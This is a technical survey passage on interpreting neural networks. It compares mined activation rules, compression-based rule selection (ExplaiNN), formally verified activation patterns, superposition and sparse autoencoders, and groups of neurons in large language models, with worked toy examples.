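Component *a* is active for four inputs, three of them in class 1, so the mined rule {a} → class 1 has a confidence of 0.75. Without the input (4, 3), the rule would have a confidence of 1 but would still be false for the network, because a large enough *b* always outweighs *a*. A solver would find such a counterexample even if the data contained none.

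If *a* is active and *b* is inactive, the network always predicts class 1. When *b* is zero, *c* equals 0.5*a*, which is positive, and *d* is zero. This proves the rule for every pair of numbers with $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, although only two of the five inputs lie in that region.

An intervention changes a component's value while the input stays the same. For the input (1, 0), forcing *a* to zero lowers *c* to 0 and raises *d* to 0.1. This switches the decision to class 2, so *a* matters to this decision, even though the rule {a} → class 1 does not always hold.

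Proving a rule doesn't show that every component in it affects the output. Suppose, as an example not from the paper, that the first layer had another component, *e* = ReLU(−$x_1$ − $x_2$), with no connection to the second layer. Whenever *e* is active, *b* must be zero, so {a, e} → class 1 holds for every input. The rule needs both components. Without *e*, (4, 3) would be a counterexample, and without *a*, so would (−1, 0), where the two classes tie. Yet forcing *e* to zero can never change the output.

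| Rule for class 1 | Matching inputs that are in class 1 | True for every input | Effect on those inputs of forcing components to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a active | 3 of 4 | no | class 2 at (1, 0), a tie at the other two |
| a active, b inactive | 2 of 2 | yes | a tie at both if *a* is zero |
| a and e active | 1 of 1 | yes | a tie if *a* is zero, no effect if only *e* is |
| c active | 3 of 3 | yes | a tie at all three |

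### Keeping rules that compress the data

Fischer and colleagues also mine rules that are frequencies, but they use a different criterion for keeping a rule, the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best set of rules is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting the bits needed to state the rules themselves.

The supplement to *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* gives an example. A table has 100 rows, one per input, and four columns, A to D, which we can take to be components. A, B, C and D are active in 40, 35, 33 and 35 rows, respectively. Without rules, a sender has to list the active rows separately for each component, which takes 375.9 bits in total.

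The sender now adds the rule A → {B, C}, which holds in 30 of the 40 rows where A is active. Stating the rule takes 13.1 bits, and identifying those 30 rows takes another 29.7. The sender then has only 5 rows left to list for B and 3 for C, which shortens those two lists from 177.8 bits to 43.5. The total falls to 284.4 bits, so the rule is worth keeping.

A coincidental pairing would fail this test. If A and B were unrelated, B would be active in about 14 of A's 40 rows. Listing those 14 and then B's remaining 21 rows would take 105 bits, compared with 90 for listing B's rows directly. Near-duplicates fail for a similar reason, because the description already includes most of the savings they would bring.

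Real activations are noisy, so a rule can apply when only some of the components on its left-hand side are active, and hold when only some of those on its right-hand side are. The method sets a minimum number of active components for each side, choosing the two numbers that give the shortest description. A minimum of one turns "and" into "or", so a rule can start from several classes, such as "husky or malamute".

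Fischer and colleagues' algorithm, ExplaiNN, first builds rules with a single right-hand component. For each right-hand component, it ranks the possible left-hand components by how often the right-hand one is active when the left-hand one is. It tries the top one, then the top two together, and so on, and keeps the rule that saves the most bits. It then merges rules, but only those with similar left-hand sides. The resulting set isn't guaranteed to be the best, but the algorithm can handle several thousand components, while INSIDE-GNN's exact search has handled only 20 per layer.

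In a test on artificial tables with up to 500 planted rules, ExplaiNN recovered most of the rules and reported no redundant ones. The graph studies planted shapes in the input but did not test whether the search finds rules planted in the activation matrix.

### Compression compared with surprise

INSIDE-GNN's score and description length both count bits against a baseline in which components are independent. INSIDE-GNN divides a rule's surprise by its description length, whereas compression subtracts the bits needed to describe a rule from the bits the rule saves, as De Bie's alternative score does. Compression also counts the bits needed to specify where a rule holds, which INSIDE-GNN's description length leaves out.

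In the toy graphs from earlier sections, component 1 is active at 5 of the 21 nodes, all among the 10 nodes of the class 1 graphs. The rule class 1 → {1} reduces the bits needed to list these five nodes from 14.3 to 8.0, but stating the rule takes 12.0 bits, so the compression method would reject it. With ten times as many nodes in the same proportions, the rule would save about 66 bits and take only 13.5 to state, so the method would keep it. INSIDE-GNN's minimum score of 10 also excludes weak rules from small datasets, but the researchers had to choose that number, while the compression method's threshold follows from its code.

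Compression isn't necessarily better for explaining decisions. It favors any regularity in the activations, including those unrelated to the class, while INSIDE-GNN subtracts a rule's score in the other class. Compression also keeps every rule that saves more bits than it takes to encode. Fischer and colleagues got from a few hundred to 3,000 rules per run, compared with at most 60 for INSIDE-GNN. That many rules may describe a large network accurately, but they are too many to read as a summary.

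### Groups of components in image networks

Fischer and colleagues applied ExplaiNN to a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and to two large networks, VGG-S and GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The digit network has two convolutional layers, in which each filter detects the same feature at every position. The rules showed where a filter responds and for which digits. One filter detects horizontal edges, and a single rule links the top strokes of 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9.

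On ImageNet, one rule links seven flat-faced dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five components in the last hidden layer of VGG-S. The researchers generated an image that activates all five at once, and it resembles the face these breeds share. Images generated for each component alone are hard to interpret. Three rules for Great Danes correspond to three kinds of coat, which a single image for the class blends. This supports Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' objection to explaining a class with one prototype.

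As in the graph studies, the researchers judged the images themselves. One rule links jackfruit to squirrel monkeys, and they suggest comparing the fruit with the top of the monkey's head. The resemblance may be real, but people can usually find something that two classes have in common after seeing a rule linking them.

### Cutting the connections of a rule's components

They also tested whether the components matter. For each class, they zeroed the weights connecting the class score to every component in VGG-S's last hidden layer that at least one rule links to that class. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen weights to the same class score. Zeroing the weights chosen using the rules reduced accuracy more than the control did for every class, and in most cases accuracy fell to zero.

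This is better evidence of influence than the graph studies offer, because the input stays intact and only the connections change. But the control is weak, because many randomly chosen components are inactive for the class, so cutting their weights has no effect, and cutting negative weights raises the score. A fairer control would use other components that are active just as often for that class.

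The experiment also doesn't show that the components have to act as a group. In the final layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the components, so cutting five of them lowers the score by exactly the sum of the drops from cutting each one alone. The result also can't show which rules matter, because the researchers cut the components from all of a class's rules together.

Accuracy can fall to zero even if the score drops only modestly, because many of VGG-S's classes are similar. After the cuts, it often predicted a similar class, such as spotted salamander instead of fire salamander or dumbbell instead of barbell.

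### Patterns that guarantee an output

Gopinath and colleagues set a different standard, which allows no exceptions. Their patterns, written σ, require some components to be active and others to be inactive, and leave the rest free. A pattern counts as a property of the network only if

$$\forall X:\ \sigma(X)\Rightarrow F(X)\text{ is in class }c.$$

Here *X* ranges over every possible input, not just those in the dataset. INSIDE-GNN's best BA2 rule would fail because each of its 16 exceptions is a counterexample.

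To find candidate patterns, they record which components in a layer are active for each input and train a decision tree to predict the network's output from this record. Each path through the tree is a candidate. They discard any path with exceptions in the data, rank the rest by support (the number of inputs that match the path), and pass them to the Reluplex solver.

Patterns that fix the states of more components are easier for the solver to prove but cover fewer inputs. If a pattern fixes every component, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. Each component left free may give the solver two cases to consider. If the solver finds a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues fix more of the layer's components and try again.

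Their main example is a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 components and gives one of five instructions, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". One pattern in layer 5 matched about 109,000 of the 384,221 inputs, all of them "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved a stricter version in five minutes, but only after the researchers had fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 components. They don't report how many inputs match this version.

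The guarantee therefore requires giving up a short description. The list of candidates is also long, since the tree for layer 5 produced 6,084 patterns across the five instructions. The largest pattern for "weak left" matched only 120 inputs.

The patterns are useful as intermediate steps in proofs. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove directly that a certain range of distances, angles and speeds always leads to the instruction "clear of conflict". It took seven minutes to prove the same result in two steps, first that those inputs produce the layer 5 pattern and then that the pattern produces that instruction.

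If a network is too large for the solver, Gopinath and colleagues suggest accepting patterns whose accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold. This accuracy is the same measure as confidence in rule mining, and it gives no guarantee for new inputs. The researchers used such patterns to let a larger digit-recognition network stop early when a pattern matched. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.0%.

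### A pattern as a definition of a class

To verify an image network, a solver usually proves that changing a known image by less than a certain amount doesn't alter the decision. But real images of the same digit differ from one another by much more than that. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) instead verifies one pattern per class, made up of components from all hidden layers.

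They find the pattern by simple counting. If a component is active for at least a share δ of the training images of a digit, the pattern requires it to be active. If it is inactive for at least that share, the pattern requires it to be inactive. All other components are free. A lower δ gives a stricter pattern, because more components qualify. For the digit 1, in a network with four layers of 256 components, the results were:

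| δ | Test images of 1 that match (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ at 0.99, the solver Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image matching the pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit, while verified neighbourhoods of the training images cover none. Marabou also proved that no image can match the patterns of two different digits.

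Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. It defines what this network classifies as a 1, which is a weaker claim. The matching region may include images that no person would recognize as a digit. The network may also correctly classify a 1 that doesn't match the pattern, as it probably does for most of the other 16% of test images.

The method has had less success with photographs. The researchers tested it on CIFAR10, a set of small colour images, using a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU components. They verified patterns only in combination with a limit on how far an image could differ from a known one. At the widest limit they tried, they succeeded for three of seven images, and they checked each image against only one wrong class.

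### Shorter patterns with the same guarantee

The pattern for the digit 1 fixes the states of 745 of the network's 1,024 components, which is too many for a useful summary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) shorten these patterns by removing the condition on one component at a time and running Marabou again. They leave the condition out if the proof still works and restore it otherwise.

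| Network and class | Components fixed at first | Components fixed at the end | Test data covered at first | Test data covered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis, class 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, class 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% |
| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

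The shorter patterns still guarantee the class and cover nearly all the test data. This is a good result for the digit network, but a pattern of almost 500 conditions is still far too long to read. The starting coverage for the digit 1 is lower than the 84% in the earlier paper, though both use the same network and δ. The researchers describe the sizes of their starting patterns as consistent with the earlier work but don't comment on the difference in coverage.

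A class can have several different minimal patterns, and the one the procedure finds may depend on the order in which it tries the components. The pattern may also not be minimal, because the researchers kept a condition whenever Marabou took longer than five minutes, without knowing whether it was necessary.

They describe the remaining components as essential and as evidence of causal links between components and the network's predictions. But a component can belong to a minimal verified pattern without influencing the decision. In the small network, component *e* belongs to such a pattern but can't influence the decision because it has no outgoing connections. Testing a component's influence requires an intervention that changes its value, whereas freeing it in a proof only removes a condition on the inputs.

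The solver can't handle VGG-19, whose fully connected layers have 8,192 of the components being studied. The researchers instead estimated minimal patterns from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make the network answer wrongly. The patterns matched about 40% of each class's training images and none of the adversarial examples in a further test. This suggests that they could help detect attacks, but the result was shown only for the images tested, not proved in general.

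### Related work from 2024 to 2026

Each activation pattern also applies to only one network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this limitation by deriving specifications from established algorithms for the same task. People can compare these specifications with what they know about the task and apply them to other networks, which they can't do with a list of component numbers.

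Proofs can also cover more flexible rules, such as those in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) that apply when at least, at most or exactly a certain number of conditions are true. These resemble the noise-tolerant rules of Fischer and colleagues, but the conclusion must hold for every input a rule applies to.

A proof can also be about removing components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies circuits, which are parts of a network that can reproduce some of its behaviour. One of its algorithms finds a circuit that would fail the chosen standard of faithfulness if any single component were removed. This guarantee is tied to what each component does in the computation, unlike the verification of an activation pattern.

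### What this means for rules in graph networks

A rule of the INSIDE-GNN kind can't be proved for all graphs if the network averages its node vectors. If we add many copies of a class 0 graph to a graph that matches a rule for class 1, with no edges between them, the matching node keeps its vector because it isn't connected to the copies. But with enough copies, their vectors dominate the average and the network outputs class 0. This argument, which is not from the papers, works for any activation rule that needs only one matching node. A provable rule would have to limit the size of the graph or require a minimum share of matching nodes.

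An intervention would be easier. An experimenter could run the network on a molecule, set the rule's components to zero at every matching atom, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. Unlike the deletion test, this would leave the molecule intact and separate the effect of the rule's components from that of other components active at the same atoms. As a control, the experimenter could set the same number of those other components to zero. The altered vectors might still be unlike any the network normally produces, so repeating the test with values copied from non-matching atoms instead of zeros would be worthwhile.

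None of the papers on INSIDE-GNN, DISCERN or ActiMine-GNN reports an intervention on the components of a mined activation rule, and no such experiment on a graph network appears to have been published elsewhere.

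## Whether single components are the right unit

Activation rules are made of statements like "component 6 is active at this node". These statements may be poor units if treating a component as either active or inactive loses too much information, or if one component represents several unrelated things.

### What zeros and ones leave out

Components with values of 0.01 and 5 both count as active, although the second adds 500 times as much to the next layer's sums. Changing the cut-off can change which rules exist. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give the values behind the toy matrix, which lie between 0 and 0.4. If a component had to exceed 0.1 to count as active, component 1 would be active at only one node, in G1. The rule {1, 6} → class 1 would no longer cover G2, and no set of active components would separate the classes.

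Zero is still a sensible cut-off for these networks. Suppose we multiply all the weights leading into a component by 10 and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10. The network's outputs stay the same for every input, but the component's values are now ten times as large. This would change the activation matrix if the cut-off were 0.1, but not if it were zero. Raj and Mileo similarly say that coding activations as zeros and ones removes arbitrary differences in scale. But this only shows that values from different components aren't comparable, and the difference between 0.01 and 5 within one component is still real.

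Training also determines which inputs put a component above zero, usually partly through a bias, a constant added before ReLU. The printed formula for the graph networks has no bias, but the BA2 network must have had one, or some extra input. BA2 nodes have no labels, so they all start with the same vector, and without a bias or extra input they would all have the same active components.

Raj and Mileo use a separate cut-off for each component, which could account for differences in scale, but they don't report the cut-offs they chose or any results for other cut-offs. A simple test of how much the choice matters would be to raise each component's cut-off to the median of its positive values, mine the rules again, and count how many of the original rules reappear.

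In many large language models, zero is not a natural cutoff for calling a component active. The Llama models, for instance, use a smooth function with a gate instead of ReLU, so a component's value can be negative and is almost never exactly zero. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing both it and the signs of the outgoing weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Researchers therefore define "active" in other ways. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) uses an adjustable threshold on a component's output. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counts a component as active if removing it changes the model's output vector by more than a set amount. This definition would suit activation rules well, because it excludes components that are above zero but have no effect. Its drawback is the computation needed to test each component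 by removal.

### Inactive components and counts

A rule made only of active components can miss an obvious difference between classes. In the toy matrix, every node of G1 and G2 has component 3 or component 6 active, while G3 and G4 each have a node where both are inactive. The condition "3 and 6 are both inactive" therefore identifies class 0 perfectly. No set of active components can do this, because every set that matches a node in G4 also matches one in G1.

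A harmless molecule may have nothing in common with other harmless molecules except that it contains no toxic group. To express that, a rule has to require that a pattern be absent from every node in the graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues propose adding negation to the rules for this reason, but the version that Kamal and colleagues later tried still describes a single node.

Counts, the other extension they propose, can express the absence of a node, because "no node" means "fewer than one". ActiMine-GNN's final rules already allow such conditions, so they can describe a class by what is missing.

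### More features than components

A more basic problem is that a layer may represent more features than it has components. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible vectors, instead of its own component. Researchers call this superposition. The directions have to overlap, so a component can be active for several unrelated features. The overlap does little harm as long as few features occur at the same time.

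Take a layer with two components and three features, A, B and C:

| Features present at a node | Vector | Row of the activation matrix |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 1 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 1 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1 1 |

Component 1 is active for features A and C, and component 2 for features B and C, so neither has a single meaning. But if A and B never occur at the same node, the two components are active together only for C. This is an ideal case for activation rules, because the set {1, 2} identifies a feature that no single component does.

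If A and B do occur together, the group {1, 2} can mean either C or the pair A and B. Suppose C occurs at 100 nodes and the pair at 50 others. C is then absent from a third of the nodes that match {1, 2}. The activation matrix doesn't record the difference between the two cases, but the network may still be able to separate them, since a component in the next layer with weights of −0.6 and 0.8 would be active for A and B together but not for C.

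None of the papers on activation rules for graph networks tests for superposition. Superposition seems likely in at least some of these networks, because each layer has 20 components, while the DD dataset has 90 kinds of node label and AIDS has 38. The first layer can't have a separate component for every label, although it may not encode rare labels. Superposition could also explain why DISCERN produced an amine fragment and a vinylidene group for the same Mutagen rule, but so could a flaw in DISCERN.

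### Replacing components with learned features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the overlapping directions. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its own input, in this case a vector **x** from one layer of the model under study. It first turns **x** into a longer list of numbers **f**, the learned features, and then rebuilds **x** from them:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

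Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. As *Position* (2025) explains, the autoencoder may have more features than the input has entries, but only a few of them may be nonzero at once. A common way to enforce this is to minimize

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

where the second term penalizes the total strength of the features.

In the example above, an autoencoder with features in the directions of A, B and C can describe C as itself, with a total strength of 1, or as 0.8 of A plus 0.6 of B, with a total of 1.4. The penalty is lower for the first description, which is correct. But if A and B are both present, each with a strength of 1, the correct description has a total of 2. The autoencoder can rebuild the same vector from 1.25 of C and 0.25 of B, with a total of 1.5, so the penalty is lower for a description that includes C, even though C isn't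 present.

Real autoencoders have related problems. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used artificial data with two hidden dimensions and found that autoencoders learned common combinations instead of the underlying features. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". A standard autoencoder must either dedicate a feature to the name or represent it as "star" plus "coffee", which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that involves both. An activation rule over those two features would have the same ambiguity.

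Autoencoders are least reliable for features that often occur together, which are the ones activation rules are meant to find. The training method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) recovers all the features only if they occur together rarely enough. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that correlated features break autoencoders that are too narrow, and *Broken Latents* examines similar failures in toy models. One of these is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one, which then stays inactive where it should be active.

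Groups are still needed when the components are learned features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each feature corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing a single feature usually affected many concepts, so a feature with a clear meaning doesn't necessarily give precise control over the model's behaviour.

### Which learned features are active together

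Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), looked for groups of autoencoder features in the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, they compared autoencoders with 768 to 49,152 features. They recorded which features were active at each token (a word or part of a word), using a cut-off of 1.5 for GPT-2 Small to reduce noise. In the wider autoencoders, about 30 features were active per token.

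They then compared how often each pair of features was active together with the rate expected if the two were independent, an assumption similar to the one INSIDE-GNN's background model makes about components. To form groups, they scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens at which both features were active by the number at which at least one was. They then removed the weakest links until no group had more than 200 features.

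Most features were independent, but a small fraction formed groups. These groups became smaller as the autoencoders became wider. This suggests that some of the groups found in a narrow layer arise because the layer has too few units, and that rules mined from wider autoencoders might need fewer features each.

Clarke and colleagues found a group in which a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" are both active for phrases in between. As the first weakens and the second strengthens, the meaning moves from "many of" to "almost all of". A rule requiring both features would match all of these phrases but couldn't distinguish them, because they differ only in how strongly each feature is active. The researchers also found groups of features for different meanings of one word, such as "how", with several active when the meaning is ambiguous. Such a group reflects the model's uncertainty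 rather than a feature made of several parts.

The set of active features can also be unstable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) used 200 sequences of sentences, each starting with "This is a …" and a noun, then adding up to five adjectives one at a time. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features active at the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and most of the features active at "shovel" should stay active. The share that switched off grew with the number of adjectives.

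This would be a serious problem for rules that require every feature in a set to be active. If each feature had an independent 20% chance of switching off, a six-feature rule would still hold in only 26% of cases. With a 60% chance, it would hold in 0.4%. The real losses should be smaller because a mining algorithm would tend to select stable features, but the noise-tolerant rules of Fischer and colleagues look better suited to this kind of data.

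Many of the lost features hadn't disappeared completely. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of them had been active in an earlier layer. For about 80% of those, the value before the autoencoder's cut-off was close to zero at the noun, and few values were strongly negative. As with the toy matrix, a small change in value can decide whether a rule matches. Bolik and colleagues also showed that, on artificial data, wide enough autoencoders can preserve features as expected, so the instability isn't inevitable.

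### Rules in large language models

No published work appears to have mined activation rules, which pair a set of components that are active together with a decision, from a large language model. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* is one of the studies that come close. It codes each component as active or inactive and looks for components that are active more often for texts the model was trained on than for other texts, which amounts to looking for rules with a single component.

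*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) also attaches rules to single components, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But these rules are conditions on the input, such as "the first operand is divisible by 3". They predict when replacing a component's value with a baseline will change whether the model succeeds at a task. Replacing all the influential components found for arithmetic eliminated at least 97.6% of the correct answers tested.

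Of the 1,749 influential components found across six combinations of model and task, only 399 had a rule that predicted the component's effect well on new examples (a correlation of at least 0.70). So a single component can be influential without having a simple description. Either superposition or a poor choice of conditions for the rules would produce this result.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for groups of components in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million texts, they estimated each component's influence on the next token by multiplying its value by the gradient of the prediction, and kept the five most influential components in each layer. They linked components that appeared together in these lists unusually often, then divided the network of links into groups of at most 128 components.

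The researchers tested the groups on new texts by setting components to zero. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction and if keeping it, while removing almost everything else of the same kind in the same layers, preserved the prediction. Removing all of those layers' components also had to change the prediction, because otherwise keeping the group might not be what preserved it. For 10.3% of the texts, at least one group passed in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

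These results are good evidence that ordinary components are useful units for some behaviour, even without an autoencoder. Shilov and colleagues also cite a study by Arora and colleagues that found explanations of subject–verb agreement built from components to be as compact and accurate as those built from autoencoder features. But no group passed for nearly 90% of the texts. The model may handle these texts in ways that small groups can't capture, or the method may have missed the right groups. The method also assigns each component to only one group at each level of detail, which rules out the overlaps that superposition would create.

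Size is one obstacle to mining activation rules from such a model. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these components, compared with 20 in the graph networks. One Llama layer therefore has about 103 million possible pairs, and the number of possible sets has 4,316 digits. The model also chooses among about 128,000 tokens instead of two classes, so an analyst would have to pick a narrower decision, such as the choice between "is" and "are".

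Autoencoder features might be easier to mine even though there are more of them. With only 30 active at a token, there are just 435 pairs, and algorithms like FP-growth work well on such sparse data. But the rules would describe the autoencoder's version of the model, including its errors.

### One feature in several layers

INSIDE-GNN and ActiMine-GNN both mine each layer separately, so the same feature can appear several times. In a graph network, every node's vector feeds into its own vector in the next layer. If a component in layer 1 responds to nitrogen, later layers can easily pass that information on. Mining could then produce three rules about nitrogen that each look like a new finding.

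ActiMine-GNN's published rule sets contain this repetition because each layer's decision tree sorts all the graphs into classes. For BA2, the three trees have 34 rules in total, although the network only has to distinguish a ring from a house. Raj and Mileo mention training one tree on the patterns from all the layers instead. Such a tree would rarely need to test the same feature twice.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that INSIDE-GNN could treat rules from earlier layers as prior knowledge. This would take more than a small change to the background model. The model treats cells as independent, so learning that a component is active in layer 1 does not change its predictions for layer 2. It would have to include links between layers, such as the rules that Fischer and colleagues mine between neurons in different layers.

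Measuring the repetition first would be easier. Every layer's activation matrix has the same nodes as rows, so an analyst could compare the nodes that two rules match, using the overlap score that Clarke and colleagues use for pairs of features. Rules with nearly identical matches would probably describe one feature, although two different features that always occur at the same nodes would also produce identical matches.

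Repetition can also be part of how a model works. One group found by Shilov and colleagues makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". It consists of six components, each in a different layer, out of 86,016 components in those layers. Removing all six changed the prediction drastically, while removing any one made almost no difference. Mining each layer separately would at best find six unrelated one-component rules, and testing them one at a time would suggest that none mattered.
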